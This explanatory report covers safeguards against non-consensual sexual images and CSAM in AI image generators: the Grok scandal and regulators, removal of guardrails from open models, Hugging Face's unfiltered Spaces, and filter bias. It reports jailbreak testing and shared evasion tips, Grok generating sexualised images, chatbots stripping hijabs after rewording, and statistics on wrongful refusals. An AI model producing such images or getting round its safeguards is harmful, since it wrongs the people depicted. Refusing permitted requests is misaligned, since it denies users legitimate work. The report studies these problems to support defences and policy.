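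X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. xAI sent many journalists the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". The Grok account had posted an apology on December 28 for sexualised images of two young girls, but a chatbot can generate an apology without anyone at the company investigating what went wrong.

### Where the investigations stand

Canada's privacy commissioner announced on June 11, 2026, that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. The main UK and EU cases are still undecided.

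In the UK, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12. It planned its own tests of Grok on X in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, says the regulator will now focus on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will publish provisional findings and let the company respond before making a final decision. It planned another update before the end of the year.

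Ofcom also found that some unverified accounts could access pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X fixed this, and Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the case for now without deciding whether X had broken its duties to children. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the investigation.

Ofcom's investigation leaves out the standalone Grok service, the product with the most explicit output. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because UK online safety law covers only some chatbots and some of what they generate. That month, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a separate investigation into whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and had suitable safeguards against harmful edited images.

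In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating whether X had broken EU data protection law. Irish police had 244 investigations related to Grok by March 3, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material.

The European Commission opened its case on January 26 and had not reached a decision by December 3, according to Vergnolle. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM on X a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X or closely connected to it. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December.

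Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted much faster, blocking Grok in January. All three had restored access by February 1. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X or xAI added safeguards or promised changes. A block can pressure a company quickly, but it also cuts off users who have done nothing wrong.

### ChatGPT and Google's image models

Grok's rivals also have gaps. In June 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported weaknesses in ChatGPT's guardrails. In October 2026 testers found that they could still get recent OpenAI and Google image models to produce nudity.

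Such findings show what a determined person can get from a product, but not how often an ordinary user gets it. A tester who succeeds once in 200 attempts and one who succeeds with every simple request can both report that their model produces nudity, although the second model is far more dangerous on a public service.

Researchers studying Grok on X counted pictures that ordinary people had asked for and received, mostly without any special skill. These counts are much better evidence of harm in everyday use than a successful attack in a laboratory.

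Outsiders can't easily make a similar count for ChatGPT because its images are private unless users share them. OpenAI's own tests, described earlier, suggest much stronger safeguards than Grok had in early January, but they don't include a separate rate for non-consensual images of real people. Rival products may also have avoided a similar scandal partly because their failures are harder to see.

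Overall safety ratings don't show which product is safer either. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) judged Grok unsafe for teenagers, citing weak guardrails, poor identification of under-18s and frequent sexual and violent material. This rating and the group's later one of ChatGPT for Teens are warnings to parents, and neither includes a failure rate for comparing the products.

A fairer test would send the same simple requests to every product, using photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. Each request would ask for a mildly or strongly sexualised edit, and some would state that the person shown had not consented. Testers could repeat each request several times and publish the share that succeeded. They would also need to test the app, the website and any social network separately, because Grok's safeguards differed greatly between them.

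Attack tests are still worth doing because a difficult attack may become easy once people share the technique. Indicator cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users were exchanging tips for getting sexual images out of Grok. People with no technical skill can copy a tip that works, so the number of ordinary users who receive forbidden pictures depends partly on how quickly the company fixes the weakness.

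## What changes when anyone can download the model?

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives up most of its control over the model. Anyone with a copy can run it without filters, and the developer can't ban them or recall the file. The only safeguards included in the download are those built into the weights, and further training can undo most of them. The websites that host models can still prevent some abuse, because many people find and try models there. Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, was doing little to prevent it in mid-2026. AI Forensics found that only 3% of the popular tools it checked had any filter, and that seven of nine leading image-editing models undressed a woman when simply asked to.

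### What travels with the download

| Safeguard | After release |
|---|---|
| Request and output filters | Separate programs, which a user can leave out |
| Steering during generation | Part of the surrounding software, so a user can turn it off |
| Age checks, logs and bans | Gone, unless the user goes through somebody's hosted service |
| Refusal training | Stays in the weights, but further training can remove it |
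| Concept erasure | Stays in the weights, but further training often restores the concept |
| Filtered training data | Leaves less to restore, but a user can teach the model what is missing |

People routinely remove refusal training from models. Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their guardrails had been removed. The article is mainly about cyberattacks, but removing guardrails can also affect a model's refusals to write sexual content.

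Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard, because the user has to train the model on new material rather than restore a suppressed ability. The best evidence comes from language models. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data, and the model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. Nudity is a harder case because explicit pictures are much easier to find than specialist biology texts, and a model that can already draw skin and bodies has less left to learn.

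### Erasure that anticipates retraining

Some researchers try to make erasure last by planning for what users will do to the model later. Ordinary erasure looks for weights θ that make H(θ) small, where H measures how readily the model draws the forbidden concept. ResAlign, a method published in 2025, also considers F(θ), the weights after someone has fine-tuned the model. In simplified form, it minimises:

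H(θ) + H(F(θ))

The second term can change which method looks best. In the dog experiment described earlier, Co-Erasing had a lower failure rate than ResAlign before DreamBooth training (2 versus 12) but a higher one afterwards (30 versus 14). Adding the two rates favours ResAlign, with a total of 26 versus 32 for Co-Erasing.

Running a full round of fine-tuning at every step of the erasure would take far too long. ResAlign instead assumes that a fine-tuned model ends up close to where it started:

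F(θ) = the θ′ that minimises L(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

L(θ′) is the model's error on the user's new pictures, and the second term grows as the weights move away from the released version. A larger γ allows the weights to move further. ResAlign also simulates several kinds of fine-tuning, so that the protection doesn't depend on a single kind.

ResAlign and the newer SHACE both held up well in the dog experiment, where the retraining was innocent. Someone who deliberately trains a model on explicit pictures is much harder to defend against.

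Tests of such methods can also be too optimistic. In work presented in 2025, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two methods for protecting language models and found that ordinary random variation in the retraining could change the result a great deal. A developer should therefore repeat the retraining many times, with different settings, before calling a safeguard durable.

### The AI Forensics study of Hugging Face

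Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, along with 1.5 million "Spaces", which are small apps that let people run a model in a web browser. Users write most of these apps, and many are free to try. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined the apps' code, the models behind them and the requests people send.

They collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 generative tasks on June 25, 2026, up to 100 per task, and used a language model, GLM-5.2, to review the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3%, or about 15, had an output filter, and none checked the user's words or uploaded picture. Most of the filters were Stable Diffusion's safety checker from 2022. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a code review can miss a filter that runs on another company's server.

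Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves couldn't produce nudity. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore gave the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain six-word request to undress her, without trying to get around any safeguards. Seven models complied. The results kept her face and position, according to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026). ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse this kind of request, as Stan noted in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026).

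One request per model shows what the models can do but doesn't give a failure rate for any of them. The nine models were also a separate sample from the Spaces in the code review, so the two results can't be combined into one figure for the whole site.

The researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4 model classified the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

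| Kind of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

About 95% of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise were women. Only 3.6% of requests involved someone recognisable. Some of the others may have been invented, since the researchers couldn't tell which uploaded pictures were real.

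Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable for Spaces that are advertised that way, but the figure could be too high for a typical image editor. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so a few users who kept rewording failed requests could account for many of the 1,081 submissions. The study is strong evidence that people seek out these tools for abuse, but weaker evidence of how many do.

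### Hugging Face's response

According to a letter that US Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face on July 30, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said it would not be technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hassan asked what technical limits had prevented such filtering and how many Spaces the company had removed.

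Hugging Face's rules already ban sexual content that involves minors or is made without explicit consent, so the dispute is about enforcement. France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities, as Loupia reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026). The Commission said it was examining them, according to Brandstätter in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026).

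Hugging Face may be right that it can't easily filter everything. Each Space runs its author's own code, and some send the work to another company. But a host can test an app without watching its users. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, describe a prototype that identifies Spaces capable of undressing people. It flags an app if the result passes two checks:

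similarity(face before, face after) > τ₁ and sexual content score > τ₂

The first check distinguishes this from an ordinary nudity filter. An app that replaces the woman in the picture with an invented nude may be producing lawful adult content, while an app that keeps her face can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

Requiring both checks reduces wrongful flags but misses more cases. If each check catches 90% of the cases it should, and their mistakes are independent, a test that requires both catches 81%. Three independent tests would catch 99.3% of capable apps at least once. A host can repeat the test with little effort, using synthetic faces so that nobody is harmed.

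Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time, 83% used Gradio, a tool for building AI demos that also lets other software send them requests. A host could therefore test most of them automatically. The prototype found several Spaces that could undress people, but Bouchaud and Faddoul don't give an error rate. They also acknowledge that it can miss sexualised pictures of clothed people and fakes of celebrities made without an uploaded photograph. A host would have to test again whenever an author changed the app. Even so, the prototype answers much of Hugging Face's objection.

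### What else a host can do

Requiring filters in online demos is probably the most useful step, because it protects people from users who have no technical skill. A host could offer authors a standard filter and decline to list any public image editor that lacks one. Someone could still download the model and run it at home, but that takes more effort and usually a powerful computer.

A host can screen uploaded models by checking names, descriptions and sample pictures for signs that a model depicts a real person or is meant to undress people. Models trained on CSAM are harder to find because the host can't lawfully generate pictures to check. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining the model's parameters, its embeddings and the path it takes while removing noise, without producing a picture. The proposal still needs controlled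 experiments, so hosts can't yet rely on it.

Hugging Face lets authors require users to share contact details or wait for approval before downloading a model. This leaves a record of who took the file and may deter casual abuse, but an approved user can still pass the file on to others.

**Removing models built for abuse** is the easiest step for hosts to justify, and they don't need a new detector for many of these models. Hugging Face has often acted only after somebody else found them. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, from the AI news site Transformer, reported that Hugging Face told the site in July 2025 that its team was always working on identifying such content and that people should report it. Hugging Face then removed some of the models. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported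 that many others were still there, and that most of the users it had identified earlier appeared to have kept their accounts.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai is a site for sharing image models, many of them small add-ons that let a general model produce a particular style, object or person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women.

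Civitai used to allow models of real people but ban sexual pictures of those people. It could enforce that rule on its own site, but not on the computer of a user who had downloaded a model. In May 2025 it banned the models as well, under pressure from payment companies. Civitai depended on card payments for its online image generator, and it lost its card processor that month anyway.

Payment companies can force a change much faster than a court, and Civitai might have kept the models without their pressure. But they act mainly on their own view of risk. They can push a site to drop lawful adult art along with abuse, and artists have no right of appeal. They also have little power over someone who shares models for free.

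After the ban, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The ban may therefore have made most of these models harder to find, although the two counts may not cover the same files. Hosts could block unaltered copies by sharing hashes of the model files they remove, much as platforms share hashes of abuse images, but altered files would need a different check.

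Cooperation between a few companies could have a large effect. A small number of models, including Alibaba's Wan 2 family, produce a disproportionate share of the explicit AI video online, and a few sites distribute most variants of these models.

### Who is responsible for a downloaded model?

The company that trained a model, the person who modified it, the app's developer, the host and the user may all be different parties. According to Transformer, Hugging Face executives once wrote that "responsibility lies with society as a whole" for deepfake pornography. That may be true of the wider problem, but it doesn't specify what any of these parties should do.

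AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated systems, has warned about liability for open models. The concern is serious because a developer can't see how strangers use a downloaded model or take it back, and a university team couldn't afford to be liable for everything they do with it. If every later abuse led to a legal claim, perhaps only the largest companies would release models, or nobody would. Outside research would also suffer, because most of the erasure studies described earlier relied on versions of Stable Diffusion that anyone could download.

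In INHOPE's *Unifying Voices Worldwide* (2026), seven child-protection organisations, including NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, called for an immediate global ban on tools that make nude images from clothed photographs. They also want the companies, developers and individuals who create or distribute these tools to face legal and criminal consequences.

These positions conflict more over general image editors that can undress people than over apps built to do so, which have no good use to protect. The seven models that complied in the AI Forensics test were the kind people also use to remove a background or restore an old picture. Banning every model that can undress people would remove many useful tools, but exempting every general model would let developers ignore an obvious danger.

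A fairer rule would judge developers on what they could have done before release. By 2026 any developer of an image editor could foresee that people would use it to make fake nudes of others. The developer could search the training data for CSAM, limit the adult material in it and test the finished model with pictures of consenting adults. Holding a developer responsible for skipping those steps is much easier to defend than blaming it for every version a stranger makes later.

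Hosts have less excuse when the abuse happens on their own computers. AI Forensics argues that lacking "the means or will to moderate" shouldn't exempt Hugging Face from responsibility for tools it deploys. This argument is persuasive for Spaces, where the company can test an app and switch it off the same day, but weaker for a file that someone downloaded two years ago, which neither the host nor the developer can control.

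## Who is wrongly blocked, and what does stricter filtering cost?

Stricter filters mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong, because permitted requests far outnumber forbidden ones. In an August 2026 audit, one filter flagged 16% of harmless requests in standard American English but 44% of the same requests in Chicano English. In another test, chatbots refused to remove a woman's dress in a picture but removed her hijab, which suggests that exposed skin is a poor measure of harm to the person shown.

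### The price of one prevented miss

The service described earlier receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are forbidden. Suppose the company makes its filter stricter, so that the miss rate falls from 5% to 1% and the wrongful-block rate rises from 1% to 4%:

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests missed | 500 | 100 | −400 |
| Permitted requests blocked | 99,900 | 399,600 | +299,700 |

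The company blocks about 750 additional permitted requests for each miss it prevents. That is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 750 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

On a service that permits nude paintings but bans pornography, a miss lets an adult get a pornographic picture of an invented person, while a wrongful block denies a painter a life study. The miss is not 750 times as bad as the wrongful block, so the company should keep the original threshold. But most people would accept far more than 750 wrongful blocks to prevent one sexual picture of a child.

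The price also depends on how rare the forbidden requests are. With *b* for their share of all requests, *w* for the wrongful-block rate and *m* for the miss rate:

extra wrongful blocks per miss prevented = (1 − *b*) × rise in *w* / (*b* × fall in *m*)

If only one request in 100,000 sought CSAM, the same change would wrongly block about 75,000 requests for each additional CSAM request it caught. Blocking 4% of all traffic would then be hard to defend, even to stop CSAM. A company can avoid this problem by applying the stricter threshold only where the risk is concentrated. If a quarter of the requests that combine a young person with sexual language are forbidden, the stricter threshold wrongly blocks about two requests in that group for each additional forbidden one it catches.

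A threshold suitable for withholding a picture may be too low for punishing someone. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had closed the account of a father who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

### The dialect audit

Kim and colleagues tested whether filters treat the same request differently when it is written in another dialect of English. They took the 4,616 requests in standard American English described earlier and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five dialects, producing 23,080 more. To check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, they had a different model translate them back and compared the results with the originals.

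They ran all the requests through the same three text filters as before:

| Variety of English | Harmless requests flagged by NSFW-T | Harmless requests flagged by LatentGuard | Harmful requests missed by OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 71.5% |
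| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 74.6% |

NSFW-T scored a request for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, so only the second version exceeded its threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's model hardly ever flagged harmless requests in any variety, but it missed harmful ones slightly more often in dialect.

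A filter can flag more requests because it has become stricter or because it has become worse at telling harmful from harmless. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that accept both pictures and text, uses a standard method to separate the two:

separation = z(share of harmful requests flagged) − z(share of harmless requests flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. From the audit's figures, NSFW-T's separation is 1.58 in standard English, 1.64 in African American English and 0.87 in Chicano English. The filter could tell the two kinds of request apart as well in African American English as in standard English, but it behaved as if its threshold were lower for African American English. In Chicano English its separation was almost 50% lower than in standard English,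 and changing the threshold would not fix that.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the filters were reacting to unfamiliar text in general rather than to dialect. They added random typos to the standard requests until their embeddings had moved as far as those of the dialect versions. The typos changed NSFW-T's wrongful-flag rate by less than half a percentage point, so the dialect itself caused the increase. The result for LatentGuard is less clear, because typos alone raised its wrongful-flag rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, which could account for most of the increases in the table.

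Safeguards inside the generator differed too. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the request's embedding, noticeably spoiled 20% of harmless pictures requested in standard English and 40–50% of those requested in dialect. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture during denoising, spoiled fewer than 1% in every variety. These figures are approximate because spoiling was measured as a drop in how well the picture matched the request, which ordinary changes of style or layout can also cause. Without a safeguard, the generator produced about as much harmful content in dialect as in standard English.

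A large weakness of the audit is that no native speakers wrote or checked the requests. Some of the machine-written ones contain heavy slang and respelling that people may rarely use when they ask for a picture, so the real differences could be smaller. The audit also couldn't test complete commercial services such as Midjourney.

The remedy seems to require little extra data. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier only on standard English, its accuracy for the worst-served group was 68%. Once dialect examples made up 1% of the training data, the average gap in wrongful flags fell to about a tenth of a percentage point. They tested the classifier on requests made in the same way as the training examples, so real dialect would be harder, but developers have little reason not to try this.

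### Women's bodies, art and health

Filters also make more mistakes about some subjects than others. The Guardian tested commercial image classifiers in 2023 and found they rated photographs of women as more sexually suggestive than similar photographs of men. Microsoft's classifier gave a picture of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96% and one of two men in underwear 14%. It also rated a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination as explicitly sexual, with 82% confidence. Those products are more than three years old, but a generator trained on data filtered this way can still carry the bias, as OpenAI found with DALL-E 2.

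In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed complaints on Reddit and found that users often had romance and artistic work blocked as sexual. One Midjourney user, puzzled by a rule about naked breasts, asked whether a male torso was allowed.

The evidence on LGBT content comes mostly from text and older platforms. In 2017 YouTube admitted that its optional filter for mature videos had wrongly hidden many LGBT videos. Proebsting, Anigboro and Crawford (2024) tested filters used on generative AI and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag text about identity groups than other text. A likely cause is that words such as "gay" and "lesbian" often appear in pornographic or abusive text online, so a classifier learns to treat them as warning signs. This evidence doesn't show how often image generators refuse harmless requests,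 such as one for a picture of two men holding hands.

### How often do generators refuse harmless requests?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built a benchmark for wrongful refusals by image generators. It has 4,600 harmless requests that sound risky, in nine categories, and 1,785 harmful counterparts. Their definition of harmful sexual content leaves out sex education and wellness. They tested about 200 requests of each kind per category, or 100 for ChatGPT, and counted a harmful request as handled safely if the system refused it or drew something acceptable. For sexual topics, the results were:

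| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro, strictest setting | 62.0% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 34.0% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with its safety checker | 7.5% | 39.7% |

Across all nine categories, safer systems tended to refuse more harmless requests, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a trade-off between safety and usefulness. But refusing more harmless requests doesn't always make a system much safer. In the sexual category, Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless requests as the developer version of DALL-E 3 but handled only about one more harmful request safely out of 200. The benefit might have been larger if the benchmark had included disguised requests.

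These refusal rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only requests that another model tended to refuse. They also rewrote the harmless requests to try to avoid refusals. For sexual topics, this lowered refusals from 68% to 50.5% for Imagen 3 and from 36.5% to 7% for ChatGPT, but only 66% of the rewritten requests kept their original meaning.

Newer systems still differ widely. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how image models handle stereotypes, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. For requests about race, the Google model's figure was 44.0%. Some of the benchmark's requests may deserve a refusal, but Nano Banana 2 also failed in all three attempts to draw a bartender who had just taken an order. These results don't measure sexual content directly, but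 they show that one leading company's model can answer almost every request in a set where another's leaves about a fifth unanswered.

### Is exposed skin the right thing to detect?

On October 1, 2026, the Guardian published a test in which a reporter asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated portrait of a woman. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok did so, and Google's Gemini refused at first but complied after the reporter reworded the request. Anthropic's Claude cannot edit images and said it would not have made this edit anyway. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reported that ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

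ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress, though Grok offered to replace it with underwear. ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing the dress would expose her body, whereas a hijab is a head covering. When pressed, ChatGPT agreed that uncovering a woman's hair can violate her privacy or religious practice.

The test was small, and the pictures showed no real people. A chatbot's account of its own refusal is also weak evidence of how the safeguard works. But a nudity filter would produce this pattern, because hair isn't on its list of body parts.

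The Guardian ran its test after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament, shared a photograph of a Muslim woman that someone had altered to remove her hijab and long dress. It isn't known which software made the picture. In November, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X over pictures that she says Grok posted in January under a photograph of her. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports her claim that some showed her in lingerie and one without her hijab, and that X at first hid them only from her. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

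Image tools can also remove a woman's hijab when the user hasn't requested it. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* describes repeated cases of this in tests, and suggests that the training data contained too few women who wear a hijab. An output filter that checks for skin would not block any of these pictures.

Detecting exposed skin is a reasonable way for a service to keep explicit pictures of invented people away from children, but it is a poor test of whether an edit wrongs a real person. A better rule for uploaded photographs would be to compare the original with the edit and check whether the edit uncovers something the person had covered. This would treat removing a hijab and removing a dress alike, and it would also catch the many bikini pictures that Grok made.

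The rule would wrongly block a woman who wants to see her own hair in a new style, and a family removing a sun hat from a holiday photograph. Limiting it to religious dress would allow the hat edit, but the software would then have to distinguish a headscarf worn for faith from one worn for warmth. Some people will also reasonably object to calling an uncovered head intimate imagery, since it isn't sexual, but a service can forbid the edit without using that label. Australia's Online Safety Act, however, defines intimate images to include some pictures of people without the religious dress they always wear in public.

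The same rule works for ordinary users with a good reason, if the service lets them show it. For example, someone who has verified that the face in a photograph is their own could edit out their headscarf.

### Unclear rules and unexplained blocks

People can't avoid a wrongful block if they don't know the rules. Gao and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, read the policies of 14 US text and image generators in late 2024. The rules were spread over 44 pages, and almost no company kept all its rules on forbidden content in one place. Only five of the 14 clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions rather than blocked requests.

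The researchers then studied 130 Reddit discussions, with 3,839 comments, about six of the products. Users generally agreed that the filters stopped plainly malicious requests, and some were grateful. But users of five products complained that harmless requests failed, and users of all six complained that decisions ignored the creative context. One user found that the word "headshot" blocked a request for a portrait. Another received only three of four pencil sketches of foxes, and ChatGPT replied that it didn't know why the fourth was withheld.

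Some of the consequences lasted. One person whom OpenAI banned over DALL-E requests took five months to get their account back. Another received so many warnings "for nothing" that they stopped using the tool. Reddit complaints can't show how common these experiences are, because people rarely post about requests that worked and the products have changed since 2024. But they are good evidence of how wrongful blocks harm people, which an error rate doesn't measure.

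Gao and colleagues recommend clear policies in one place, specific explanations and working appeals. The University of Chicago's summary adds that companies should publish their banned terms and, where possible, use warnings instead of blocks. A warning suits a violent scene in a novel, where the writer can confirm the purpose and continue, but not a request to undress a colleague in a photo, because the person harmed never sees the warning.

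Companies can reasonably reply that a detailed explanation helps people evade the filter. A user who learns which word caused a block can replace it, and one who sees the score can tell whether each change is working. Publishing a full list of banned terms would make evasion easier still. But secrecy gives limited protection. Kim and colleagues cite work by outsiders who inferred how DALL-E's filters operated without help from OpenAI.

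A company can say which rule applied without revealing the word or score that triggered the block. A message such as "This edit would sexualise a real person" helps honest users change their request without giving dishonest users much new information. Software can already produce such reasons. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has models explain each decision in two or three sentences and quote the relevant policy text. But the model writes the explanation after it has decided, so it may not give the real cause. ChatGPT users in the Chicago study suspected that its explanations were invented. Ant Group's filter is a better example to follow because it outputs the rule together with the verdict. For suspected CSAM, a company can reasonably say less.

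A stricter threshold requires more people to review appeals. If 1% of the wrongly blocked users in the earlier example appealed, and each case took two minutes, the original threshold would require about four full-time reviewers and the stricter one about 17. Appeals from rule-breakers would add to that workload. A large company can afford this, so a five-month wait is hard to excuse.

### Delay, computing and privacy

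Better checks take more time and computing power. If a careful filter takes two seconds per request on one processor, checking 10 million requests a day would keep about 230 processors busy around the clock and make every user wait. If a quick filter first screens each request in 0.02 seconds and passes only the 4% it flags to the careful one, about 12 processors are enough, and the other 96% of requests skip the two-second wait.

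This arrangement can also ease the threshold trade-off. The strict filter flags 9,900 forbidden requests and 399,600 permitted ones. If the careful filter clears 90% of the permitted ones and mistakenly clears 2% of the forbidden ones, the service makes about 40,000 wrongful blocks and 298 misses, down from the original 99,900 and 500. But a second filter that also misclassifies Chicano English would not help the people who speak it.

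Changing the model is slower than adding a check. *Moderator* (2024) describes a system that lets administrators write rules for particular contexts, such as forbidding a subject in one kind of picture but not another. Each rule required 10 to 30 minutes of fine-tuning. That is fast enough for a company with a few rules, but too slow for one that wants a different policy for each customer.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Requests for sexual content can reveal a person's sexuality, health or fantasies, and a filter has to process all of them to find the forbidden ones. This is a fairly small intrusion if the processing is automatic and leaves no record, but a larger one if the company stores the requests or shows them to staff. Gao and colleagues found that the policies of five of the 14 companies mentioned human review. Under its rules for Firefly, for instance, Adobe may review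 both prompts and results by hand.

Wrongful flags add to the loss of privacy. If the service stores every flagged request for review, the stricter threshold adds about 300,000 innocent requests a day to those it stores. People whose language or subject the filter misclassifies lose more privacy than everyone else, as do adults who are asked for a document after an age check mistakes them for children.

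Stored requests can also reach people neither the user nor the company intended. Hackers may steal them, and in May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. But a company that doesn't store requests can't notice repeated attempts, review an appeal properly or give the police evidence of abuse.

A company should keep different records for different risks. It can slow down repeated attempts by counting an account's recent blocks, without storing the text of each request. It can delete a doubtful request for adult fiction within days unless the user appeals, and keep a confirmed match with known abuse material for as long as investigators need it.

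## How much protection does the law require?

EU law now requires companies to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as well as remove it, but it sets no maximum failure rate for safeguards. Since December 2, 2026, general image generators have needed "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against both. A photo editor that relies only on a word list would almost certainly break the rule. One that produces a forbidden picture for 0.5% of requests from determined users would probably comply, though that won't be certain until regulators or courts decide cases. The main US federal law on these images covers publishing them and doesn't regulate the generators.

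### What the EU has banned

In July 2026 the European Union added two bans to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if it is wholly synthetic.

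Read literally, these bans would outlaw most image editors, because most can be misused in this way. The law therefore limits them. A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the EU market, breaks the ban only if one of these is true:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The system makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse.

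*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) explains that general chatbots and image generators can break the ban in the second way. An app sold for undressing people breaks it in the first way unless the people shown have consented. Under recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, such an app should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. A box ticked by whoever uploads the photograph is poor evidence, because that person may not be the one in it. A live recording by the person shown, like the one OpenAI required for Sora 2, would be much better evidence.

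The ban also applies to "deployers" who use a system to make this material, but not to those who generate it by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use, so Stanciuc (2026) seems to go too far in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up* by writing that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. Someone who uses an app at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph probably doesn't break this ban, though they may break their country's criminal law.

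### What counts as intimate material

Recital 12 defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It also lists several exclusions. Applied to some common requests, the ban on intimate material works like this:

| Output | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude of a colleague who has not agreed | Yes |
| The same colleague in a bikini | No, if no intimate parts show |
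| A realistic nude of an invented adult | No |
| A cartoonish nude of a politician | No |
| A brighter copy of an existing nude photograph | No, because it exposes nothing new |
| An existing nude photograph altered to expose more | Yes |
| A medical simulation showing a patient's breasts | No, if the patient has explicitly consented |

The bikini exclusion matters most in practice, because many of the pictures Grok posted in January showed women in swimwear or underwear, and the EU ban would not have covered them. The ban doesn't cover the removal of a hijab either. English criminal law is broader here, because it can treat a picture of someone in only their underwear as intimate.

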